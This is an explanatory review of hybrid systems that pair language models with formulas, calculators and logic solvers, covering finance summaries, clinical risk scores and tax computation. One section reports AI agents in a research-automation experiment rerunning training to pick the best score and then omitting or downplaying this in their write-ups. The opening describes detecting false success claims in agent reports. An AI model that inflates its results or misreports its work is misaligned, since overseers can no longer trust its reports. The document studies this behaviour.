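Yang and colleagues also built a detector by giving a language model, GPT-6 Astra, instructions based on the types of error they had found. The detector picks out the checkable claims in a report and compares each one with the record of the run. In a test on 2,356 claims, it caught 87.0% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the team simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

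The detector did much better than the language-model judges that struggled to recognise false claims of success in customer-service tasks. Some of the gain may come from shared standards, because the same team wrote the detector's instructions and labelled the reports. The test also left out claims that the annotators could not settle from the record. Such a detector can detect that an agent tested a plugin only against a simulated program, but it cannot determine whether the plugin works in the real one.

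### Experiments that report only the best result

The numbers in a report can come from real computations and still mislead. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI had agents invent a new method for the later stage of training a language model. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen.

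When progress stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from one run to the next, so the best of many runs can look like an improvement even when the method has no effect. During the work, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measurements. Sol did not mention its repeats in its write-up.

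For example, suppose that an existing method and a new one both score 70 on average, and that scores vary normally between runs with a standard deviation of one point. If an agent runs the new method ten times independently and reports only the highest score, that score will average about 71.5. The mean of all ten runs would stay near 70.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also slowed training. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, the figure dropped to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both write-ups also oversold the novelty of their methods, describing the mechanisms in detail while barely acknowledging the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye leave open how far the agents were cheating deliberately, and note that the write-ups were not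 directly untrue.

In hybrid-design terms, the computation worked but the formulation failed, because the agents used the best score when they should have used the average. They then did not disclose this choice in the narration. A statistical procedure could correct the inflated scores by fixing the number of runs in advance, giving the old method the same number, and comparing the averages, but it would need the complete log of experiments. A reader who has only Sol's write-up does not know that the other runs exist, and so cannot adjust for them. Comparing averages also would not show whether the method was new.

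### Summaries that change an investment judgment

Omissions can also change a decision when one model summarises a document for another. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, using documents from 100 large US companies for the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. The documents were 300 sections of quarterly filings in which management discusses the results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls. One model condensed each document into 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, classified the share return that the text implied for the next quarter as "bear" (below −5%), "neutral" (between −5% and 5%) or "bull" (above 5%).

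The second model also read the full documents, three times each, and the team averaged its probabilities to find the most likely label. A "flip" is any change from that label. Because the model does not always give the same answer to the same text, the team measured how often the label changed when it simply read the full document again. The summaries in this table come from GPT-5.4 mini, except that the last row chooses between one of its summaries and one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

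| What the second model read | Flips, filings | Flips, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| A summary of the 20 most material facts | 33.0% | 23.9% |
| A summary written to preserve context | 21.3% | 22.2% |
| The better-supported of two such summaries | 20.3% | 18.5% |

The ordinary summary therefore changed the judgment about three times as often as a plain rerun. Averaging in the results from another decision model, Claude Haiku 4.5, widened the gap. Across the two models, a rerun changed the judgment on 7.0% of filings and 5.7% of earnings calls, while a summary changed it on 31.5% of filings and 24.9% of calls.

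*Flippin' heck*, an investment newsletter (Klement, 2026), describes the labels as buy, hold and sell, and the flips as changes from buy to sell or the reverse. The actual prompt was to make a forecast from the document alone and ignore the share price and valuation. A move from neutral to bull also counts as a flip, so the figures do not mean that a third of recommendations were reversed.

A summary could be accurate and still change the second model's answer. On an earnings call, the defence company Lockheed Martin said it could not yet put a figure on the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned US missile-defence system. It also warned that older programmes might bring further losses. One summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and left out the warning. The second model answered "bull" after reading that summary, but "neutral" after reading the full transcript or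 another summary that kept both qualifications.

To test whether missing context was responsible more generally, the team split the documents into single facts and labelled each one. Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. Adding the missing context back restored the original judgment in 37% of the flipped filings, while adding background text or random facts did so in 16–19%. Missing context therefore explains some of the flips, but most remained after it was added back.

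Asking for context in the prompt helped with filings but made little difference for earnings calls. The same prompt also told the summariser that another model would make an investment judgment from its text, so the request for context may not explain all of the improvement. In the final row of the table, an agent compared two summaries, searched the original for evidence where they disagreed, and chose the one with better support. This method was not significantly better than the improved prompt alone.

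A flip is also not necessarily a mistake, because the study uses the full-text judgment as its standard without checking whether that judgment was right. Lee and colleagues report one test against actual share returns, in a commercial forecasting product, where the summaries chosen by the agent improved a measure of forecast accuracy by 8.3% over the full documents. If that result holds up, some flips may be improvements. The team withheld the absolute scores for commercial reasons, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

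Replacing the second model with a forecasting formula would remove the rerun flips, because a formula gives the same result for the same inputs. The formula could also take revenue and profit margins directly from the filing. The summary's omissions would still affect any input that had to come from text. Lockheed Martin's warning about older programmes contains no number, so the formula could account for it only if someone had decided in advance to include such warnings and how much weight to give them.

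## Clinical calculators: letting validated formulas do the arithmetic

For many medical questions, researchers have already developed a clinical risk score, a formula or set of rules that turns facts about a patient into an estimate of risk. They use the records of earlier patients to decide which findings to count and how much weight to give each one, then check the score on new patients. A hybrid design can therefore run an existing score and leave the language model to deal with the patient's notes and the doctor's question.

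### Working out a HEART score

Doctors in emergency departments use the HEART score to estimate how likely a patient with chest pain is to have a heart attack or another serious cardiac event in the next few weeks. The score assigns zero, one or two points to each of the five items in its name: history, electrocardiogram (ECG), age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A total of 0–3 means low risk, 4–6 moderate risk and 7 or more high risk.

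Suppose that a note describes a 58-year-old woman with chest pain:

| Item | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| History | Moderately suspicious | 1 |
| ECG | Normal | 0 |
| Age | 58 (ages 45 to 64 give one point) | 1 |
| Risk factors | High blood pressure and smoking (one or two factors give one point) | 1 |
| Troponin | Normal | 0 |
| Total | Low risk | 3 |

A language model can go wrong at each of the four steps. If the doctor only asks how worrying the chest pain is, the model might choose the Wells score, which is for blood clots in the lungs. That is a formulation error, and so is choosing the wrong outcome to predict when an agent builds its own model. The language model can also make an extraction error by missing a risk factor that the note only implies. If the note lists metformin, a diabetes drug, among the woman's medicines, she probably has a third risk factor. Three factors give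 two points, so her total would be 4 and her risk moderate.

Adding up five small numbers is easy, but other scores need logarithms, powers and unit conversions. When describing the result, the model could put a total of 3 in the wrong band, or tell the doctor that the patient can go home, which the score alone does not establish. It can make more mistakes if it must also explain which of the patient's features most affected the result.

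### Formulas, code and dedicated calculators

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models do this work without tools. The benchmark covers 55 common calculators and has 1,047 patient notes, each with a question asking for a value or score. GPT-4, the best of eight models, answered 20.8% of the questions correctly when it had to reply immediately and 37.9% when it wrote out its reasoning. Adding a worked example of the same calculation raised this to 50.9%.

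Without the example, each model's errors came mostly from using the wrong formula or rule. The analysis counted only the earliest error in each answer, so it understates how often the models also misread the note or miscalculated.

Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, tested how much the formula matters by adding it to the prompt. The accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Adding instructions on how to work through the calculation raised it by only half a percentage point more. GLM-4.6V had access to Python in both conditions and may have used it for some of the arithmetic, so even 51.9% may overstate its accuracy without tools.

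Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, reports an experiment by Goodell and colleagues in which dedicated calculators cut wrong answers from 88% to 16% for agents based on Llama models, and from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT models. The calculators worked better than either document retrieval or a code interpreter alone.

The errors in MedCalc-Bench suggest why. A language model with retrieval still has to do the arithmetic, and one with a code interpreter still has to recall the formula. A dedicated calculator supplies the formula and does the arithmetic.

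If Goodell's calculators made no mistakes, the remaining errors came from the steps around them. On that assumption, the GPT-based agents got all of those steps right about 95% of the time, and the Llama-based agents did so 84% of the time. The Llama-based agents with calculators made far fewer errors than the GPT-based agents without them, so the tool mattered more than the choice of model on this task.

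These figures are all error rates for final answers. They do not show how many errors came from made-up information, such as a coefficient or laboratory value, and how many came from arithmetic mistakes.

### Calculators written by a language model

*AgentMD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to write the calculators. The system searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for abstracts that describe risk scores. For each score, it wrote a program to compute the result and a guide to interpreting it. This produced 2,164 calculators, many of them for scores that had no online version.

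Three annotators checked 100 of the calculators: the 50 most cited and 50 chosen at random from the rest. The logic was correct in 87.6% of cases and the interpretation in 89.0%. Calculators most often failed the logic check because they lacked a working program, which a user would probably notice.

The team also had GPT-4 invent five test patients for each of these calculators. The system's results agreed with manual calculations in 91.6% of the 500 tests. Agreement fell to 84.0% on another 100 tests, which people wrote for ten calculators and which included more patients close to a cut-off. When a score had no online version, the manual calculation relied on the same abstract as the program, so it could not reveal anything the abstract had left out.

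AgentMD then answered 350 multiple-choice questions by choosing a calculator, running it and interpreting the result. It got 87.7% right, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4 reasoning without calculators. It chose the intended calculator for only 82.3% of the questions, so some correct answers must have come from a similar calculator or a guess.

When a language model writes the calculator, some of its errors move from individual answers into the program, where a wrong coefficient affects every patient whose score depends on it. People can make such errors too. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the calculators that came with MedCalc-Bench. One calculator had "liver disease" misspelt in the name of an input, so every patient with liver disease silently lost the points for it. The benchmark used these calculators to produce its answer key, so it marked some correct answers as wrong. GPT-4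 had also extracted the patient values for the original key, according to *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025).

Correcting a program once fixes every later result, while a language model working from memory may make a different mistake each time. But someone has to find the program's error first. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, had GPT-5.5 write 55 calculators and test each one on eight random examples, with up to four rounds of repairs. They warn that eight examples may not reach every rule or cut-off in a program. AgentMD's lower score near cut-offs suggests this concern is real. It would be safer for an expert to compare each program with the original publication and test it on both sides of every cut-off.

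In Zhong's system, a small language model reads the patient's note and fills in the inputs, and the program does the rest. It answered 86.7% of 1,100 questions correctly, compared with 69.5% for the same small model trained to answer directly. The small model extracted 97.5% of the individual inputs correctly. That sounds much better than 86.7%, but the calculators need about six inputs each. If errors were independent and any one of them spoiled the answer, the share of correct answers would be

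0.975⁶ ≈ 0.86

which is close to the actual result. This is only a rough comparison, because some input errors do not change the answer and some wrong answers have other causes. It does show why scores with many inputs are difficult even for a model that rarely misreads any single one.

### Choosing the score

A calculator cannot help if the agent picks the wrong one. *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this choice separately, with multiple-choice questions about which of 35 calculators suited a patient. On a subset of 100 questions, OpenAI's o1 was the best of nine models, with 66.0% correct, while two human annotators averaged 79.5%. With so few questions, the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (57–75% for o1 and 74–85% for the humans). Among the best models, about half of the errors came from misunderstanding the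 case or question, and only 7% from not knowing enough about the calculators.

More recent agents have a similar problem when a doctor describes a goal without naming a calculator. *MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a library of 77 coded calculators. When the request named the calculator, the best agent almost always chose correctly and got 80.2% of the results right. When the request described only a goal and the case needed several calculators, 59.5% of the results were right.

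The types of error also changed. When the request named the calculator, 929 of 936 errors involved wrong inputs, such as a misread value or an unconverted unit. When it gave only a goal, 883 of 1,120 errors involved finding or choosing calculators. The answer key may inflate this second count. For most of the goal-only cases, the team treated the calculators that MedCalc-Bench had paired with the same patient as the correct set, so an agent that chose a different but clinically sensible calculator would lose marks.

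Agents can also leave their tools unused. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a patient database, web search and Python, but no ready-made calculators, for 118 tasks with vague requests. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, selecting 66.7% of the required calculators and retrieving 71.1% of the inputs, but only 33.9% of its numerical results were correct. GPT-5 ran Python an average of 0.06 times per task and mostly relied on memory for formulas and arithmetic.

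The team then trained a 30-billion-parameter model to look up each formula and run Python every time. It got 20.1% of results correct, up from about 6% for a similar model without this training, but still below Claude Opus 4.5. Frequent tool use helped but did not make up for the weaker model's other errors.

### Findings missing from the notes

Even when an agent chooses the right calculator, the patient's record may lack a test result the formula needs. Doctors reviewed AgentMD's use of 16 common calculators on emergency department notes. The HEART score was one of two they rated poorly, because the system made wrong assumptions about missing values.

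*Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) describes a hybrid that handles missing values explicitly. A language model marks each finding as present, absent or unknown, and supports any present or absent finding with an exact quotation from the note. Code rejects the finding if the quotation does not appear in the note, then calculates every total that is still possible.

If the 58-year-old woman's troponin result were missing, her other findings would give 3 points and her total could be anything from 3 to 5. This range includes both low and moderate risk, so the system would ask the doctor for the result. If her other findings gave only 1 point, her total could not exceed 3, so her risk would be low whatever the test showed and the system would not need to ask.

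Vera Zúñiga tested this design on 1,200 artificial emergency cases with six calculators and a simulated doctor. The system put 99.4% of patients in the right risk category when a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the notes. When the system treated missing findings as normal, accuracy fell to 91.2%, and 8.5% of patients were placed in a category below their true risk. The 8.5% figure depends on the mix of cases, because Vera Zúñiga designed half of them to lack information that could change the category.

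The problem also affects real notes. Of 584 published case reports in MedCalc-Bench, only 52% contained enough information to settle the risk category, and only 13% did for the HEART score. The benchmark treats unmentioned findings as absent or normal, so it would mark a low-risk score as correct even if the agent had assumed that an unrecorded troponin test was normal. Reporting that score would be a hallucination because the note does not support it.

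### Several tools at once

Some medical agents combine calculators with many other tools, which makes it hard to tell where an improvement came from. *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent for cancer care on 20 simulated patients. GPT-4 alone provided 30.3% of the 109 statements that experts expected in its answers, compared with 87.2% when it had tools.

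The agent had a simple calculator, which it used, for example, to work out that a tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14 between two scans. But it also had web search, a database of cancer mutations, about 6,800 medical documents and several models for analysing scans and tissue samples. The comparison added all of these at once. GPT-4 could not have measured the tumour without the imaging tools, so much of the gain probably came from access to information. Measuring the calculator's contribution would require running the same agent without it.

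General-purpose tools can also bring little benefit. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenManus, an agent built on Meta's Llama-4 that can browse the web, write code and edit files. In simulated conversations with patients, the best version diagnosed 60.3% of cases correctly, compared with 51.4% for Llama-4 alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and the agent used more than ten times as many tokens. On difficult medical questions, another version scored 30.3%, a significant improvement on Llama-4's 23.2%.

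Unlike most of the calculator studies, this one also examined hallucinations. They remained common even though the agents' own safeguards filtered out 89.9% of them. This result is compatible with Goodell's because diagnosis has no single formula for a tool to run, so the language model still had to make the main judgment.

### Results for newer models

Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 and o1, and the gap has narrowed most for well-defined calculations. Krohn-Grimberghe gave GPT-5.2, with search and other tools, the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V had failed even with the formula in its prompt, and it solved 140. If it also solved every question that GLM-4.6V got right, its overall accuracy would be about 95%, or 97% after allowing for errors and ambiguities in the benchmark.

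In Vera Zúñiga's test, an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 read the notes, asked its own questions and ran the calculator. It was right in 99.6% of cases, about the same as the system in which code made the decisions. When the simulated doctor sometimes gave wrong answers or none, the agent's accuracy fell to 83.5%, compared with 87.0% for the other system. The agent also answered before it had enough information in 2.7% of these cases, which the other system never did. The notes in this test were artificial and tidier than real ones. According to *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, earlier studies of risk scores also relied on invented cases or short case reports, which lack the complexity of multi-page hospital letters.

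Without a calculator, strong models still make serious numerical errors. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, Claude Opus 5.5 detected 99.3% of the errors that researchers had planted in other calculations, but in one of its own it gave a radiation dose of 6.828 gray instead of 0.6828. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), leading models could use the weights of small simulated prediction networks to work out what the networks would do, but they failed on larger ones. With a tool that only performed calculations, they gave accurate results for networks with up to 38,401 weights.

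Models can also make errors after extracting the inputs. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* tested 11 models on 30 invented patients, using a European score for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. All the models extracted the standard risk factors almost perfectly, but their final risk categories agreed only moderately with those of a committee of cardiologists. Ten of the 11 underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it, which could lead to patients missing preventive treatment.

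Models also do much worse when a calculation is one part of a realistic case. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), ten recent systems averaged 0.77 out of 1 for identifying the relevant clinical information but 0.39 for the calculations. The best calculation score was 0.62, from OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering system.

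## Tax rules: translating cases into logic programs

Income tax involves many rules that refer to one another and have exceptions, whereas a typical clinical score combines a handful of inputs in one formula. Which tax rules apply depends on facts such as whether the taxpayer counts as married. Several research teams have therefore tested hybrids in which a language model translates a tax case into a logic program. A solver, software that works out what follows from given facts and rules, then computes the tax.

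### From a description to a tax bill

Most of these hybrids use Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. Given a question, the Prolog engine searches for a chain of rules that leads from the facts to an answer.

Section 7703(a)(2) of the US Internal Revenue Code treats people as unmarried if they are legally separated from their spouse under a decree of divorce or separate maintenance. A simplified Prolog version takes two lines:

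```
unmarried(Person) :-
    spouse(Person, Other), legally_separated(Person, Other).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and words that start with a capital letter are variables. Suppose that Alice and Bob have no children, and that a court granted them a decree of separate maintenance in March. The language model should translate this into two facts:

```
spouse(alice, bob).
legally_separated(alice, bob).
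```

The engine matches `Person` with `alice` and `Other` with `bob`. Both conditions hold, so it derives that Alice is unmarried. Another rule then applies the rates for unmarried people. In the simplified statute that most of these studies use, the tax on an income between $22,100 and $53,500 is $3,315 plus 28% of the amount above $22,100. If Alice's taxable income is $40,000, she owes $8,327.

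Now suppose that Alice and Bob have lived apart since March but never went to court. If the language model still writes `legally_separated(alice, bob)`, it has hallucinated a decree. The engine repeats the same steps and returns $8,327. Each step follows from the facts in the program, but the answer is wrong because Alice is still married and should use a different rate table. A solver can likewise find the perfect solution to an optimisation problem that a language model set up wrongly.

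An auditor could find the error by comparing the two facts with the original description, which is easier than checking a page of free-form reasoning. But the auditor has to make that comparison, because the program runs normally despite the error.

Errors of this kind are common in difficult cases. In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) had models write both the rules and the facts, then analysed hard tax cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt. In 42% or 52% of the errors, depending on the prompt, the model had the right rule but the wrong facts, such as an incorrect filing status or dependant. Another 31% or 35% involved the wrong rule, and most of the rest were errors in arithmetic or thresholds.

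### Supplying expert-written rules

The standard test for this work is SARA, a dataset that Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) introduced in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*. It contains simplified sections of US tax law and 376 invented cases, 100 of which involve calculating how much tax someone owes. The team translated all the rules and cases into Prolog by hand, and the program answered every question correctly. But they warned that small mistakes in such a program can cause "catastrophic failure".

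Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested how much of the translation a language model can do. They used the 100 cases that ask for an amount and compared three methods:

1. Direct answer: the model reads the statutes and the case, then calculates the tax itself.
2. Own rules: the model translates both the statutes and the case into Prolog.
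3. Expert rules: the model receives the hand-written Prolog rules and five similar cases with correct translations, and translates only the new case.

An answer had to match the correct tax to the nearest dollar. If a program failed to produce an amount within ten seconds, the system abstained and passed the return to a tax expert. These are the results for three OpenAI models, including the average cost per return, which the next part explains:

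| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Cost per return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Direct answer | 48 | 52 | 0 | $532.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | Own rules | 39 | 31 | 30 | $228.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | Expert rules | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| o3 | Direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
| o3 | Own rules | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| o3 | Expert rules | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60.26 |
| GPT-5 | Direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
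| GPT-5 | Own rules | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5 | Expert rules | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |

All three models gave the most correct answers with rules written by experts. When they had to write their own rules, only o3 got more cases right than it did by answering directly. GPT-5 got fewer right, but it gave fewer wrong answers because many of its programs failed to run.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules, because the expert-rules method also supplies worked examples. Those examples come from the other 99 cases, and all 100 were built for SARA by recombining parts of earlier cases. The examples may therefore resemble the test case more closely than a firm's old files would resemble a new client's return.

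With expert rules, the language model has to do little more than extract inputs, and training for reasoning did not seem to help. GPT-4.1 outscored the reasoning model o3 by 87 to 81, and DeepSeek-V3 outscored its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, by 78 to 40. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may work through the steps that Prolog would perform, when the task only requires imitating the sample translations.

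### The cost of abstention

A wrong tax return costs money, and so does an expert. Suppose, as an illustration, that a service answers all 100 returns it receives and gets 15 wrong, at a cost of $5,000 each. The average cost per return is

15 × $5,000 / 100 = $750

A more cautious service answers 60 returns, gets two of them wrong, and sends the other 40 to an expert who charges $300 each and makes no mistakes. Its average cost is

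(2 × $5,000 + 40 × $300) / 100 = $220

The cautious service spends $12,000 on the expert to avoid 13 errors, or about $923 per error avoided. If the typical error cost less than that, it would be cheaper to answer everything. For a single return, abstaining is worthwhile if the probability of an error is above 6%, because the expert costs $300 and an error costs $5,000.

Jurayj and colleagues based their cost estimates on US tax penalties. If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the full amount overpaid. If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 and by more than 10% of the correct amount, the cost is a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. Smaller understatements cost nothing. Each abstention costs $270, which is the average amount Americans spend on filing, according to the Internal Revenue Service. The estimates leave out the cost of writing the expert rules.

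By this measure, o3 with its own rules cost $47.43 per return, or 18% of the $270 average. GPT-4.1 with expert rules made only eight errors but cost $247.99. The team then had GPT-4.1 translate each case twice and accepted an answer only if both programs gave the same amount. This reduced errors from eight to five and correct answers from 87 to 81, and it cut the cost to $40.08, or 15% of the average.

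The saving came from avoiding errors. After subtracting $270 for each abstention, the remaining cost was $234.49 per return before the second translation and $2.28 after it, so a few very large mistakes, or perhaps just one, made up nearly all of the earlier cost. With so few costly errors, the averages are very uncertain. The 90% interval around $247.99 is plus or minus $342.

For GPT-5, the same check nearly doubled the cost, from $15.78 to $29.28. It removed three errors and sent five more returns to the expert, but the cost of errors stayed at $2.28 per return. The removed errors were probably small understatements, which cost nothing under this formula. The paper's discussion attributes the $15.78 result to the agreement check, but its results table shows that a single translation produced it.

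A stricter check accepted GPT-4.1's Prolog result only if the model also reached the same amount by direct calculation. All 47 answers it accepted were correct, but the cost averaged $143.10 per return, all of it from sending the other 53 returns to an expert.

### Changing the rules and the numbers

SARA has been public since 2020, so newer models may have seen its cases and answers in training. *Reasoners or Translators* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) first tested for this with a quiz that asked models to pick a case's original wording from near-copies with a few synonyms changed. After adjusting for chance, the lowest estimate of how much the model recognised was 90.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.5% for GPT-4o.

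The team then changed numbers in the statutes, in the cases, or in both. They made the same changes to the expert-written Prolog rules and recalculated the answers. A model working alone received the new statutes in its prompt, so it could still get every answer right by following the text. In the hybrid, the language model translated the case and Prolog applied the expert rules. These are the accuracy figures for GPT-5:

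| Task | Method | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a claim that involves numbers | Alone | 98% | 73% |
| Judge a claim that involves numbers | With Prolog | 95% | 95% |
| Calculate the tax owed | Alone | 80% | 74% |
| Calculate the tax owed | With Prolog | 83% | 89% |
| Judge a claim without numbers (reworded only) | Alone | 90% | 90% |
| Judge a claim without numbers (reworded only) | With Prolog | 81% | 82% |

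GPT-5's drop from 98% to 73% suggests that it had partly relied on memory. GPT-4.1, which recognised much less of the dataset, went from 80% to 84% on the same task. But the false claims in the changed cases are only about 1–5% away from the correct amount, which may make them harder to reject than the original ones. GPT-5 dropped only six points when calculating the tax, so memory may explain less of its performance there.

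The hybrid held up better, although not for every model. With Prolog, o4-mini's accuracy in calculating tax fell from 85% to 70%. The hybrid also has a built-in advantage, because the answer key comes from the same Prolog rules that it runs. If a change to the text didn't exactly match the change to the program, only the model working alone would lose marks.

GPT-5 did better alone on claims without numbers, such as whether someone counts as a dependant. These claims involve little arithmetic for the solver to do, and the translation can still go wrong. The hybrid helped GPT-4o most, raising its accuracy on the original tax bills from 10% to 82%.

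### Programs written from tax forms

Expert-written rules are expensive. Direct File, the US government's free filing system, cost $16 million and took more than two years to build. Alternatively, an agent can look up the statute as it works and run its own calculations. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) found that this raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on hard SARA cases from 30% to 60%, but lowered the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B's from 34% to 11%.

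Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, instead had language models write the rules in advance. They started from 26 federal and state tax forms and their instructions, which are more concrete than statutes. The programs are in Lean, a language that can also check mathematical proofs. The system works as follows:

1. Software finds the cells on each form and creates an empty function for every cell that needs a calculation.
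2. The language model fills in the functions by following the official instructions.
3. The system runs the program on sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax package written by people, and compares the results cell by cell.
4. If a cell has the wrong value, the language model rewrites its function. The system then tests the program again, for up to 20 rounds.
5. The team freezes the program and tests it on returns that played no part in the repairs.

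Comparing individual cells helps locate errors. Some cells depend on a chain of 30 earlier steps, so a wrong final total gives little indication of where the mistake began.

The final test used 51 returns from *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a benchmark written by tax experts. GPT-6's repaired program got 100% of the returns right. When GPT-6 calculated the returns itself, it got 66% right with web search and 38% without. The published percentages for the 2025 tax year do not correspond to whole numbers of returns out of 51. The team appears to have scored about 50 returns for the model alone and 40 for the programs, so the size of the gap is approximate.

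Most of the improvement came from writing a program, even without repairing it. GPT-6's first version scored 95% on the 2025 forms and 100% on the 2024 forms. But repair raised GPT-5.5's score on the 2025 forms from 17.5% to 95%. On the 2024 forms GPT-5.5 reached only 35.3%, mainly because one faulty formula made every return with a refund wrong. Cell-by-cell repair was not always the best method. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85% on the 2025 forms using cell-by-cell repair, but 95% when it revised the whole program after seeing the test results.

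As with the clinical calculators that language models wrote, a perfect score on test cases does not prove the program is correct. The returns used for repair covered 44% of its branches (calculations for different circumstances), and the final test covered 73%.

Formal proofs can cover every possible input. Han and colleagues took 50 cells written by Claude Opus 5.5 and tried to prove that each one always gave the same result as the reference version. They proved this for 43 cells and found inputs that gave different results for the other seven. Six of the seven differences were caused by the model's errors. In one of these, the program searched for a label without its colon, so it never counted a spouse as over 65. The seventh was caused by an error in the reference version, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 specified in the instructions.

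TaxCalcBench gives the program all the taxpayer's inputs, so the 100% figure covers the rules and the arithmetic. The benchmark does not test extracting those inputs from payslips, receipts and a client's explanations, where the error about Alice's separation arose.

### Agreement between repeated answers

The agreement check on GPT-4.1 removed some expensive errors, but five of the 86 answers it accepted were still wrong. Two translations can agree because both contain the same misreading of the case.

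In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested six language models on a related problem, without a logic program. They inserted contradictions into SARA cases, such as saying that Alice and Bob file jointly when the case also said they file separately. The models could return a tax amount or decline to answer.

The four most accurate models abstained on only 0–15% of the contradictory cases. On 63–76%, they gave roughly the same amount as for the original case and didn't mention the conflict. When the researchers ran each model three times, its answers differed on only 11–35% of the contradictory cases. A model that ignores the same sentence in every run will keep giving the same answer. However, four of the six models ran at a setting that makes their output nearly identical from run to run, so more varied sampling might have exposed more of the contradictions.

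It worked much better to ask the same models, in a separate call, whether the facts were complete and consistent. The four accurate models then flagged 75–83% of the contradictions and wrongly reported one in at most 5.5% of the original cases. Detection was best for filing status, at 95–97%, and worst for the number of dependants, at 30–59%. Some of those misses are defensible, because a child must meet certain tests to count as a dependant, so having a child does not strictly contradict having no dependants.

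This kind of check could run before a translation into Prolog. A programmer could also add a rule that rejects any case with both a joint and a separate return, but the rule would work only if the language model translated both statements. If the model dropped one, the solver would receive a consistent set of facts.

### Contracts and vague terms

SARA uses simplified statutes, and tax forms specify which numbers ordinary people should combine. Other areas of law are harder to turn into rules than tax law. In the DeonticBench analysis, choosing the wrong rule accounted for more than 93% of the errors in hard housing-law cases.

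Lawmakers also use terms such as "reasonable" and "fair" to leave room for judgment, which legal scholars call open texture. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that no one can break such terms down into well-defined factors. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), there may be no uniquely correct way to formalise the arguments in these cases. A program could still check their structure, for example whether an argument that balances several rights covers all of them.

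*XAI-LAW* (2026) handles vague terms by listing their possible meanings. In one example, the difference between robbery and snatch theft depends on how closely an object was attached to the victim's body. The program returns a separate answer for each degree of attachment, and evidence such as a photograph can rule out some of the answers. The user can see which judgment the result depends on, but someone still has to make that judgment.

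*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested a solver on real confidentiality agreements. Five models had to decide whether a statement followed from a clause, contradicted it or did neither. The team first relabelled the examples according to strict logic, which moved 71 statements from "follows" to "neither". For example, one clause limits the use of information to the purpose for which a party disclosed it. It does not strictly follow that use is limited to purposes stated in the agreement, because the clause does not say that the agreement states the purpose.

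For four of the five models, translating the text into logic and running the solver was less accurate than asking the model directly. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 45.3%, partly because almost a quarter of its programs were still invalid after three rounds of repair. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose programs all became usable, improved, from 63.1% to 74.5%. The strict labels favour the solver, so it would probably score lower if its answers were judged by a lawyer's ordinary reading of the contracts.

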